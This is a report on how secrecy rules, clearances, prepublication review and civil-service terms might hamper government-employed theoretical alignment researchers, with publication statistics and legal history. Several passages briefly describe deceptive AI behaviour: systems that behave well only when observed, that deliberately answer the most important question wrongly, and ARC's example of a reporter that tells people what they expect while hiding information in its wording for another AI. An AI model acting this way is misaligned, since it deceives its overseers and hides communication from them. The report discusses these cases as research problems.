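# Secrecy, security clearances and government employment as obstacles for theoretical alignment researchers

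## The worry about government theory teams

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern systems on data and rewards instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a system with goals that differ from the intended ones, or with a habit of behaving well only under observation. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it lies or cheats, change something and measure again. A smaller part deals with questions that experiments on existing models cannot settle, mostly about systems more capable than people.

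Since 2023 several authors have proposed that governments hire their own alignment researchers. The worry is that secrecy rules, vetting and civil-service terms would undermine the theoretical work, because theorists would lose touch with outside colleagues or turn down the jobs.

### Conceptual alignment research

Conceptual (or theoretical) alignment research proceeds mainly by definitions, arguments and proofs. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted fields by how people judge the work in them. In some fields, people measure progress with a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In ordinary science, they run experiments, which leave room for interpretation but tend to bring experts to agreement. Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, can't be checked by experiment or formal proof, so people can judge it only by thinking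 and arguing. His examples include philosophy and, within alignment, attempts to clarify what agency is and criticism of methods that nobody can yet test. His definition is narrower than the one above since it leaves out theorems, but the difference is small in practice because somebody always has to argue that a theorem's assumptions fit a real system.

Debate, for example, is a method for training AI systems whose answers a human supervisor cannot check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018. Two systems are trained to argue against each other in front of the human, who rewards the winner. This might let a judge who is weaker than both debaters find the truth. The hope is that a debater who defends a false answer must make a false claim somewhere, and that the opponent can point to that claim and break it into smaller ones until one is small enough for the judge to check.

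UK AISI, the AI Security Institute inside the UK government, described the main obstacle in a May 2025 research agenda. A dishonest debater can build an argument in polynomial time that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. The judge then sees a long argument that looks sound and an opponent who correctly says it contains an error but cannot locate it. Researchers first noticed this "obfuscated arguments" problem in experiments, so theory and empirical work overlap here, but finding rules under which the honest debater wins is a job for theorists.

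Even with better rules, a technical problem would remain. Learning theory can usually guarantee a correct answer with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, but it assumes the errors are random. A capable system might choose which questions to answer wrongly. An error rate of one in a million is tolerable when errors are random, but it could be disastrous if the system gives its one wrong answer to the most important question.

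Few people work on alignment theory. *PSA*, a June 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the groups its two writers knew to be working directly on aligning superintelligent systems: the Alignment Research Center, which pursues a line of research by Paul Christiano; a new organisation then called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind; and some scattered academics and independents. One reply estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". That count includes a good deal of experimental work on current models, so the number of theorists must be smaller.

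Sequent has since become Resolution, a non-profit whose founders include Irving and other members of UK AISI's Alignment Team. The founders wrote at its launch that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. They argued that small teams succeed because they keep to one programme under opinionated leaders and lose little time to coordination. They also wrote that the amount of money the field can absorb is limited partly because too few researchers are experienced enough to found new groups. AI systems now settle open problems in mathematics, which relieves part of the shortage, but the judgement of which definitions to choose and which theorems to prove remains scarce. People acquire this judgement through long experience and close mentorship, and Resolution's founders thought that the best human researchers still had more of it than any model.

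### Proposals for government projects

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) was an early American proposal for a government-led project. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to collaborate on safety and alignment. It would also build data centres with no connection to outside networks, some of them top secret, for training models too risky for a company to attempt. Hammond argued that the project would address a market failure, because companies do not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an inefficient model just because it is easier to understand, and few outside researchers have the computing power to try. He wanted the government to give independent alignment groups a large say in the project's priorities, or even recruit them to run it.

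A month later, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), by a former British prime minister and a former foreign secretary, proposed a national laboratory provisionally named Sentinel. The Tony Blair Institute, which published the report, argued that nobody yet understood advanced models well enough to regulate them by fixed laws, so the regulator would have to do research itself. A strong public laboratory would also let the state talk to DeepMind and OpenAI on equal terms. The institute's precedent was the 1940s, when leading mathematicians and physicists worked directly on security problems, and it wanted philosophers as well as scientists. It expected an ordinary public laboratory to fail, so it proposed giving Sentinel unusual freedom from bureaucracy and a high level of information security. These two conditions could easily conflict in a researcher's daily work.

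The most detailed plan is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025). It would enlarge CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, into a "CAISI+" with 80 to 150 technical staff, and raise its annual budget from $10 million to between $67 million and $155 million. The centre would conduct and fund alignment research, as well as evaluate models and warn the president in emergencies. The plan argues that the government needs in-house experts because it otherwise has no way to check companies' own reports. Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists repeats Hammond's point that the market is likely to underinvest in experimental research with no immediate commercial use. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, treated alignment as a problem for national security agencies,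 which see uses for frontier models in intelligence analysis and military planning.

None of these is a plan for a theory team. Most of the staff would test models, and conceptual work would be a small part of the effort. That part could matter more than its size suggests. In *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (2022), Chris van Merwijk imagined several kinds of research, including conceptual work, first converging on an approach that a large effort could then refine and scale. If that order is right, a project with hundreds of engineers and no good theorists might scale the wrong approach.

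A theorist inside a government programme to build powerful AI would be bound by its secrecy rules, however harmless the theory. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites that call as a sign that the state may seek more control. It adds that companies alone may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model, which is a security reason for the state to be involved.

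Governments can also pay for theory without employing theorists. The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 and backed by UK AISI and others, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. In the UK government's announcement of the fund, Irving called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time". In the United States, DARPA (2026), the military's research agency, described AI Forge, a joint programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The programme gives university researchers access to frontier models and computing.

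### The worry in four premises

The first premise is that much conceptual work develops in informal public discussion. The main venue is the Alignment Forum, a public website where alignment researchers post finished and unfinished work, which also appears on LessWrong. In a typical exchange about UK AISI's agenda, a reader sorted the team's theoretical problems into two groups and suggested a missing third, notions too large to formalise before anyone applies them, such as systematic human error. A member of the team proposed shrinking the problem by assuming that human judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions and having the debate protocol report uncertainty whenever the choice of that fraction could flip the answer.

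One exchange proves little about a field. Better evidence would come from checking where influential ideas first appeared, whether later papers cite forum posts, and whether those papers credit commenters. The premise would weaken if the important exchanges happen in offices and private documents. Resolution's founders lean toward that view, since they think science moves fastest when very talented people work in the same building and talk regularly.

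The second premise is that government employment would restrict researchers from taking part in this discussion. The relevant evidence includes both written rules and what government researchers have actually posted. These can differ, because a nervous manager may block posts that the rules permit, and approval under strict rules may be routine. A government researcher wrote half of the exchange about human error, which is a small counterexample to the premise. Government funding can also bring restrictions for people who never join a government. When *AICRAFT*, a DARPA-funded scheme for testing alignment researchers' ideas, invited applications, a reader asked who would own the results and what hurdles there were to publishing them.

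The worry also assumes that theorists lose much of their productivity when they are isolated. Carlsmith's account of conceptual work suggests how this could happen. If people can judge such work only by arguing about it, a theorist with few people to argue with has lost the main check on error. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual work even in open fields such as philosophy. Some of the damage would then be uncaught mistakes, which would not show up in a count of papers.

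Daniel Kokotajlo described an extreme case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). In a secret AGI project, a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, and officials would hesitate to consult outsiders because each one could leak. Kokotajlo estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, though that figure is a guess. His scenario involves a company's project with White House involvement, which is very different from a dozen theorists in a government office, but secrecy would limit outside help in both cases.

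How much contact a theorist needs probably depends on the problem. UK AISI judged that most of the questions on its list were modular, so that a researcher could understand and work on one without a full picture of the rest. A complexity theorist with a well-posed question might do perfectly well working in secret. Finding the right question is harder to do alone. Resolution's founders wanted constant contact for that work, because groups that share ideas every six months will exchange them only a few times if superintelligence is a few years away. The history of theoretical work done in secret would help show how much contact theorists need, as would measurements of what happened to scientists who lost contact with colleagues.

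The fourth premise is that few people can do the work and enough of them would refuse the posts. How many refusals would be enough depends on the team's design. If 300 people did direct alignment work, a team of ten would need one in thirty to accept. A project that depended on hiring one of the few people with their own research programmes could fail after three or four refusals. Surveys and records of who joined and left governments are relevant here. The size of the pool also matters, and it can change. UK AISI thought that the number of theorists could grow tenfold on existing problems alone, and hoped to find them among specialists in fields such as complexity theory who had never worked on alignment.

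Candidates may turn down government jobs for reasons other than secrecy. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argued that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require officials to sell shares, make the government uncompetitive with industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* likewise found that federal hiring rules make it difficult to recruit technical talent quickly and to keep it. A theory team could fail because candidates refused jobs for these reasons, even if it were free to publish everything. Isolation, by contrast, does harm only if public discussion matters, the job restricts it and the loss is large.

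### Four arrangements that people confuse

"Secret government work" can mean four different things, and they restrict a theorist in different ways.

| Arrangement | What it attaches to | What it means for a theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work | Information whose release, a government has decided, could harm national security | No discussion of that information with anyone who lacks authorisation |
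| A job that requires a clearance | The person, whom the government investigates first | A wait and a possible refusal, but freedom to discuss unclassified ideas unless another rule forbids it |
| A job with publication review | The person's writing | A delay before outsiders see a paper, and perhaps a forum comment |
| Ordinary civil-service employment | The contract | Government pay scales and conflict-of-interest rules |

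Secrecy, clearances and government employment can each occur without the others. Members of the US Congress read classified documents without holding clearances or civil-service posts. A mathematician working for a contractor may need a clearance only because the office next door holds secrets, even though all of their own proofs are unclassified. A retired intelligence officer may have to submit a manuscript for approval years after giving up both job and clearance. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, recruits AI research scientists into civil-service jobs and does not list a clearance among the things CAISI looks for.

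The proposals mix these arrangements. CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research, and an isolated high-security computing facility for the most sensitive models. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the same plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes using secure sites at the Energy and Defense departments for top-secret computing that the Commerce Department cannot originate. A theorist in the research directorate could in principle hold an ordinary job and post on the Alignment Forum outside work hours.

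Theorists may face pressure towards secrecy more because of their tools than because of their theory. Resolution's founders expect that some of the strongest models will stay out of general use for long periods, and that companies may refuse to share them with groups with weak security. A debate protocol needs no protection itself, but a theorist who wants to use an unreleased model to find flaws in it may have to work in a secure room, whether or not the employer is a government.

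## Where conceptual alignment ideas are published and discussed

The publication record offers evidence for and against the premise that conceptual work develops in public discussion, but any count of published work leaves out whatever people never post.

### How the Alignment Forum works

The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), its creators thought that publishing immediately and letting readers vote on quality would suit a young field better than journals and conferences. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The two sites share a database, and Forum members can promote a good LessWrong post to the Forum.

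In 2021 the AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members, and only they could post or comment without review. To become a member, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough. Anyone else could submit a post and get a decision within three days. In the meantime, the post was on LessWrong, where anyone could read it and reply.

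This gatekeeping has annoyed people. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, described applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. The student later co-wrote a Forum post and could not answer the comments on it. The Forum made submission easier in August 2021, but newer accounts can still face a lengthy screening. To avoid this, the founders of Resolution put Geoffrey Irving's name first, out of alphabetical order, when they announced it in 2026.

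A government theorist could take part with just a LessWrong account, without becoming a member. Waiting for an employer's approval would be a bigger problem. The AI Alignment Forum invites any thought that a researcher would bring up at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, and such a remark loses much of its value if approval takes a month. When the Forum's staff asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, new theory scored highest, at 4.4 out of 5, and informal discussion of research methods and assumptions scored 4.1.

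Finished papers usually go to arXiv, a public repository where researchers post manuscripts without waiting for a journal. arXiv has no comment threads, so authors often also post a summary on the Forum, where the discussion happens.

### Counts of posts and papers

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, then used a language model and a clustering algorithm to sort them by subject into five clusters. Theory was mostly on the Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

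Posts made up three quarters of the collection, but that share overstates the Forum's importance because a post can be two paragraphs long or a summary of someone else's paper. The original search also missed some relevant arXiv papers, which a classifier trained on the collection found. The difference between theory and applied work is more informative than the total, but it reflects the field before ChatGPT, when far fewer people worked on alignment.

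Newer counts use other methods. Arb Research, a consultancy, catalogues the field every year, and its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the team went through all Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, and arXiv papers that matched a few key phrases or came from about 120 safety researchers. They kept about 800 links, up from 300 the year before, partly because they had searched more thoroughly.

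*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 65 outputs for the nine research agendas under "Theory", about 8% of its total. Sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a network's internal activity into readable parts, has 44. The theory outputs include both papers and forum posts. Under agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what an agent with goals is, the review lists a paper by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter and an essay that John Wentworth posted under a forum username. UK AISI's research agenda, also a forum post, is one of four outputs on asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes safe given enough data and computing power.

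Very little conceptual alignment research reaches the main machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three of these conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. It put 2,328 under AI safety, and only 27 of those under agent foundations. Some theory will be among the 164 papers on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that people cannot check directly. Philosophy and pure complexity theory have their own journals and meetings, so these conferences are the wrong place to look for them. Even so, 27 papers in eight years is very few for a subject that people regularly post about on forums.

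Theory has also become a smaller part of the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a database of 323 events such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, shows the share of events about foundations and strategy falling from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The first percentage is based on nine events, and the author warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was researched. The field grew so much over this period that the number of theorists may not have fallen.

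These counts support a modest version of the premise, that someone who read only conference papers would miss most conceptual alignment work. Judging whether public replies improve that work requires looking at individual cases.

### Two ideas that outsiders worked on

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posted a report on "eliciting latent knowledge". It describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look normal, even if the system's internal calculations represented the theft. ARC wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using those calculations.

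People can grade the reporter only on cases they understand. On those cases, a reporter that gives the true state of the vault, as far as the system has worked it out, would do as well as one that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. The answer matters when the video misleads people, and those are the only cases where the two reporters differ.

In January 2022 ARC offered prizes for methods for training a truthful reporter, and it looked for a counterexample to each proposal. Several entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with a task, because a truthful reporter has more information to pass on. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that tells people what they expect to hear and hides the extra information in its choice of words, where only the other system would find it.

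ARC announced the results in March. It had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes. Some entries contained tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The contest gave ARC a better understanding of which methods fail, but it didn't solve the problem. Later that year ARC turned to a related plan to explain a model's normal behaviour mechanistically and flag outputs that arise in some other way. It is hard to tell from outside whether the entries contributed much to that change.

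The nearly 200 proposals ARC received are weaker support for public discussion than their number suggests, because a small group of specialists had already thought of most of the ideas in them. But ARC could not have known beforehand which proposals would be new.

Outsiders made a more specific contribution to a later ARC problem, which Eric Neyman of ARC posted in February 2025 as *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The principle is that if a computation has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a short explanation that a computer can check. Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a unique string of 3n bits. Of the possible inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros. In a random circuit, each of these has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so around 2ⁿ of them should do so. The probability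 that none do is roughly e^(−2ⁿ), which is tiny even for small n.

Some circuits have none because somebody built them that way. The conjecture is that some fast checking procedure accepts a short explanation for every such circuit, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If it is false, some networks may have important properties that nobody could explain concisely, which would be a problem for ARC's plan.

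In October 2025 John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson published a paper that moved the question from circuits to neural networks. A statement about coincidence needs a baseline for what counts as random. They proved that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function, the non-linear step applied at each unit, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function does not meet this condition unless it is shifted downwards. Networks that meet it could replace random circuits in the conjecture, which would bring the conjecture closer to the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

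*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists both works under an agenda with an estimated one to ten full-time staff. A group that small benefits a great deal when an established complexity theorist takes up one of its problems. Publishing a precise question brought this about, and comment threads had little to do with it. A government team that could publish such questions twice a year might get much of that benefit.

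### Private conversation and shared offices

The comment threads are often short. On LessWrong's *Agent foundations* page, a technical post from April 2024 on formalising the structure of agents has six comments. A March 2026 post on a mathematical model of ideal agents has four, and a 42-minute essay on decision theory from July 2026 has three. An announcement of an online course in learning theory has 33. These few posts are not a representative sample, and one good objection can be more useful than many polite comments.

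Much of the argument happens outside published posts and papers. *Researching Alignment Research* names talks, shared manuscripts and instant messages as other channels that researchers use. Arb Research leaves out private Google documents and Discord chat servers, and says that its review mostly captures work already clear enough to write a paper about. This is a serious gap for this report, because theorists most need someone to talk to while an idea is still early and confused. Researchers also discuss ideas at workshops, and some of that work is later published. For example, the organisers of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, posted its proceedings on LessWrong in April 2025.

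The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, chose in 2018 to withhold most of its results.

Resolution's founders make the best case that working in one place can substitute for public discussion. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley. They argue that partial successes in different specialisms can fill each other's gaps, and that people notice these connections only when they talk often. For example, a complexity theorist studying debate between two AI systems might prove that the best strategy for both debaters is honest. The proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, and whether it does is a question for learning theory. A learning theorist in the same office could raise the problem in casual conversation.

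A closed government team could copy some of this. Most theory agendas with a staffing estimate in Arb Research's catalogue have ten or fewer full-time staff, so a team of ten would be at least as large as most of them. Its members could still read the Forum, because secrecy restricts what researchers share far more than what they read.

Breadth would be harder to copy, because the connections that Resolution's founders describe run between specialisms, and ten people cannot cover many of them. Their main example began with UK AISI's theorists working on what behaviour to reward in training, and Timaeus, a non-profit that applies a branch of geometry to machine learning, working on when during training an intervention has most effect. The government team found the partner it wanted outside government, which would have been much harder if its work had been secret.

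Colleagues who share an office and a director tend to converge on similar ideas, which would be another difficulty for a larger closed team. Resolution's founders think that safety research inside AI companies has already narrowed to too few approaches, and they worry that the same could happen to them. They plan to give each research director control over hiring and direction. Although they argue strongly for a shared building, they do not regard it as a substitute for publication, and they plan to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused.

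### AI systems as correspondents

Models can now do several things for which a theorist used to need other people. They can prove research-level theorems. Resolution's founders cite AI's recent disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's famous guess about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Models can also search for counterexamples and recall obscure results from neighbouring fields. If ARC ran its contest today, it could probably generate many of the 197 proposals itself with models, since the human entrants so often had the same ideas.

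This helps closed teams in particular. They can discuss secret work with a model running on a secure network without disclosing it to anyone outside, if the model's developer agrees to install it there. The team would have to keep the model up to date and supply it with recent public posts, which is inconvenient but manageable.

Models are less help with choosing definitions and assumptions. Resolution's founders warn that when work depends on that kind of judgement, some mistakes will be very hard to catch. Making proofs easier to produce could even increase the need for human critics. A team that can produce fifty theorems in a week has to decide which of them bear on a real system, and its members may share the assumption that makes most of them irrelevant.

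Arb Research used language models for limited tasks in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* and checked the results. Ten friends read the draft, and the team asked 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew best. After publication, a reader pointed out in the comments that three listed works by the company AE Studio had invented titles, and that a supposed critique of them linked to a placeholder address. The reader knew the company's real publications and could supply them. The errors had got past every private check, even though invented titles are much easier to spot than a bad definition.

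## Rules on classification and publication

Secrecy law and terms of employment both affect whether theorists in government jobs can take part in public discussion. Secrecy law defines what nobody may publish, and the terms of employment define who must review a draft before it is released. The terms of employment usually matter more for conceptual alignment research, because little of it comes close to the legal definition of a secret.

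### What the US government may classify

Most classification in the United States follows the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorized official may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe how its disclosure could damage national security.

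The ownership requirement protects people outside government. If an independent researcher with private funding proves a theorem about debate, no official can classify it under the order, however alarming the result is. A government employee's theorem meets the requirement from the start.

The eight categories of information that can be classified include cryptology but not alignment. The nearest ones to alignment are scientific matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security. A general theorem about debate fits neither well. A proof that a training method fails would fit much better if the air force used a model trained that way, because the proof would then describe a weakness in a military system. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts when the combination reveals something that the separate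 facts don't. A theorist's list of the flaws in one deployed model could therefore be classified even if each flaw was public.

Section 1.7(b) forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". This protects most theory, but officials decide which research is clearly related. CNAS has argued that alignment is a problem for national security agencies, and the more widely officials accept that argument, the weaker this protection gets. Officials must leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, but the order gives nobody a right to sue if they classify it anyway.

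A classified result stays secret for up to ten years by default, or up to 25 if the classifying official thinks it sensitive enough. It remains classified even if it leaks, so a government theorist could be unable to comment on an idea that people outside government were already debating on the Alignment Forum. Cleared staff who think a classification decision is wrong may challenge it and appeal to an interagency panel.

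These parts of the order appear to be unamended, and some of their wording is much older. The order reprinted in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) already reserved the "Top Secret" label for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

*Basic policy* (1983), a regulation of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, names only two grounds for classifying information, the president's order and the Atomic Energy Act. The Act covers "restricted data", meaning information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and their use to generate energy. This data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish a freelance writer's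 explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, based on unclassified research. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case. Congress has amended the Act many times but has kept restricted data to nuclear subjects. It would have to pass a new law to treat alignment theory this way, and that law might not survive a First Amendment challenge.

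The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private citizens, but only when they apply for patents. Defence agencies inspect applications, and if one objects to disclosure, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. More than 5,000 orders are in force, and an inventor who breaks one can go to prison for two years. Alignment theorists can avoid the Act by not applying for patents. They can't patent a theorem, though they might be able to patent a training method based on one.

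National Security Decision Directive 189, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1985, is the main policy on restricting government-funded research at universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results are ordinarily published and shared. Agencies are supposed to classify such research if it needs protection and otherwise leave it unrestricted, unless a statute requires something else. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, and no president is known to have amended it. Because it is only a policy, a president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

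Agencies also restrict research that isn't classified. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" Information and Other Controls* (2006) describes the controls they added after September 2001, including new labels and restrictive contract clauses. One standard Defense Department clause bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a project without approval, unless an official has declared in writing that the project is fundamental research. Theorists who take DARPA money should ask for that declaration before they sign. It would answer much of a reader's question about AICRAFT's publishing hurdles.

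### Prepublication review

Many people who have had access to secrets must also submit writing to a government office before anyone outside sees it, even if they are sure it contains no secrets. This duty, called prepublication review, comes from agreements they sign in exchange for access. The standard agreement for the most sensitive intelligence covers any writing, including fiction, that describes such intelligence or the activities behind it. It gives the government up to 30 working days to reply and has no end date.

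The Supreme Court upheld this kind of agreement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The court still ruled that Snepp had breached a position of trust, and awarded all his profits to the government. Three justices dissented.

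Five former officials sued to narrow the review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were too vague about what authors had to submit, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. One of them, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the Defense Department to review his book about interrogation. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, mainly because of *Snepp*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

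Suppose a complexity theorist spends two years at an intelligence agency studying the security of AI models and then joins a non-profit. For the rest of their life, they will have to consider whether each new paper or post on that subject touches on what they saw, and submit it for review if it does. Under *Snepp*, wrongly deciding not to submit something is expensive even when no secret gets out. The theorist also cannot challenge classification decisions through the procedure in the Obama administration's order, because that procedure excludes documents under prepublication review.

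Civilian science agencies also review papers, but mostly to check quality. At NIST, colleagues check the technical content and an editorial review board approves the manuscript before the author sends it to a journal or public repository. Authors no longer have to submit papers for this review after they leave. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, defines research in almost the same words as Directive 189. Its managers may not hold back a research paper because of what the findings imply for policy or budgets, but a paper that directly discusses policy loses this protection. This matters for alignment researchers because papers about technical failures often end with recommendations for governments.

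### British rules

Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the security and intelligence agencies commit an offence if they disclose anything about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule to other people by notifying them. For ordinary civil servants, prosecutors must show that the disclosure was damaging and concerned one of a few subjects, such as defence, international relations or intelligence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and defendants cannot argue that they acted in the public interest. The National Security Act 2023 replaced older espionage laws but left the 1989 Act in force.

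A UK AISI theorist would almost certainly commit no crime by posting a general theorem about debate, because it falls under none of these subjects. The day-to-day rules are in the Civil Service Management Code, which requires civil servants to get clearance before publishing or publicly discussing anything that draws on official information or experience. The Civil Service Code also forbids them to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave the civil service.

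Neither code sets a deadline for a reply or creates a central office to review scientific papers. A department could approve a paper in an afternoon or take months, so a theorist considering a job there should ask recent staff how long their approvals took.

### One theorem, four employers

Suppose a researcher proves that in a new version of debate, an honest debater with polynomial computing time can beat any dishonest opponent. The proof uses no secrets or unreleased models. The steps the researcher must take before posting it depend on their employer.

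| Employer | Before a draft goes online | Before a forum comment |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Clearance from the department, which managers can handle | The same permission, which a manager can give in advance for a whole topic |
| NIST | Technical review and approval by an editorial board | Usually a supervisor's agreement if the comment explains approved work; more review if it contains new results |
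| A nuclear weapons laboratory | Classification check and formal release by the laboratory | Nothing new if the comment repeats released material; otherwise another check |
| NSA | Prepublication review | Prepublication review |

UK AISI wants its researchers to produce the theorem. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote a public paper on this problem while working there, and his colleagues have answered technical questions on the Alignment Forum. The rule about official experience covers almost everything they say about debate, so they can take part only because managers are willing to approve it. A new minister or a press scandal could change that even if the rules stayed the same.

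The NIST employee faces more paperwork to publish a paper but has less reason to fear a refusal. The difficulty comes earlier, when the theorist has half a proof and wants to ask strangers whether a lemma is true, because an editorial board is poorly suited to reviewing unfinished work. If a supervisor treats the question as informal scientific conversation, the theorist can post it the same day.

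Most staff at the weapons laboratories work for contractors, but they do their research for the government, so officials could classify it. A reviewer trained in nuclear classification would find no nuclear information in a theorem about debate. Los Alamos scientists regularly post papers on arXiv with the laboratory's release number, so the review is routine. Holding a clearance makes little difference to such a paper, although the holder must not comment on classified information that has leaked.

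The NSA mathematician has the hardest time because complexity theory is close to the agency's own work. The reviewer has to check whether the theorem, or a trick in its proof, resembles something secret. Because of compartmentalisation, the author may not be allowed to know what it resembles, so the agency could refuse permission without explaining why. A wait of thirty working days is tolerable for a paper, but in a comment thread the discussion will have moved on.

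A theorist who used classified test results would face restrictions closer to the NSA mathematician's, whichever US agency employed them. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies, in consultation with NIST's director and others, to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A CAISI theorist who saw those results would have to keep them out of every later paper about the same models. A government theory team that wants to publish freely might be wise to avoid such results unless it needs them.

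### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Most of these rules do not apply to theorists outside government, but governments have tried to control such theorists' work before. The best-documented attempt concerns cryptography. Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work in the field. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, followed by Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, published methods that let strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. These publications alarmed the NSA, the US code-breaking agency.

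In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, in a letter that talks on cryptography at its coming conference might violate arms-export rules because foreigners would hear them. Meyer wrote as a private member, and a Senate committee later concluded that the agency had not asked him to. His letter still made Stanford's lawyers worry about the students who were due to speak, so Hellman gave their talks while they stood beside him. It also led MIT to stop sending out copies of its paper for several months. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make private scientists get permission before publishing cryptographic ideas.

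The Invention Secrecy Act gave the government a stronger legal basis. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, he was sent a secrecy order that forbade him to discuss the device under threat of prison. His chancellor protested publicly, newspapers covered the story, and the government withdrew the order in June.

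The agency also tried to use research funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of a proposed project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency would then control publication, and the foundation eventually paid.

By then the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, was asking for some form of advance review. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought academics and the NSA's top lawyer together to find a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send the agency their cryptography papers while also circulating them to colleagues. The NSA could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme began but lost importance during the 1980s. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to hold back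 a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, but somebody gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

In January 1982 Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that scientists in other fields, including computer hardware and software, accept reviews like those in cryptography. Many scientists were furious. Later that year the National Academies recommended leaving most university research open, and Directive 189 followed in 1985. The policy that now protects federally funded alignment theory grew partly out of the dispute over cryptography.

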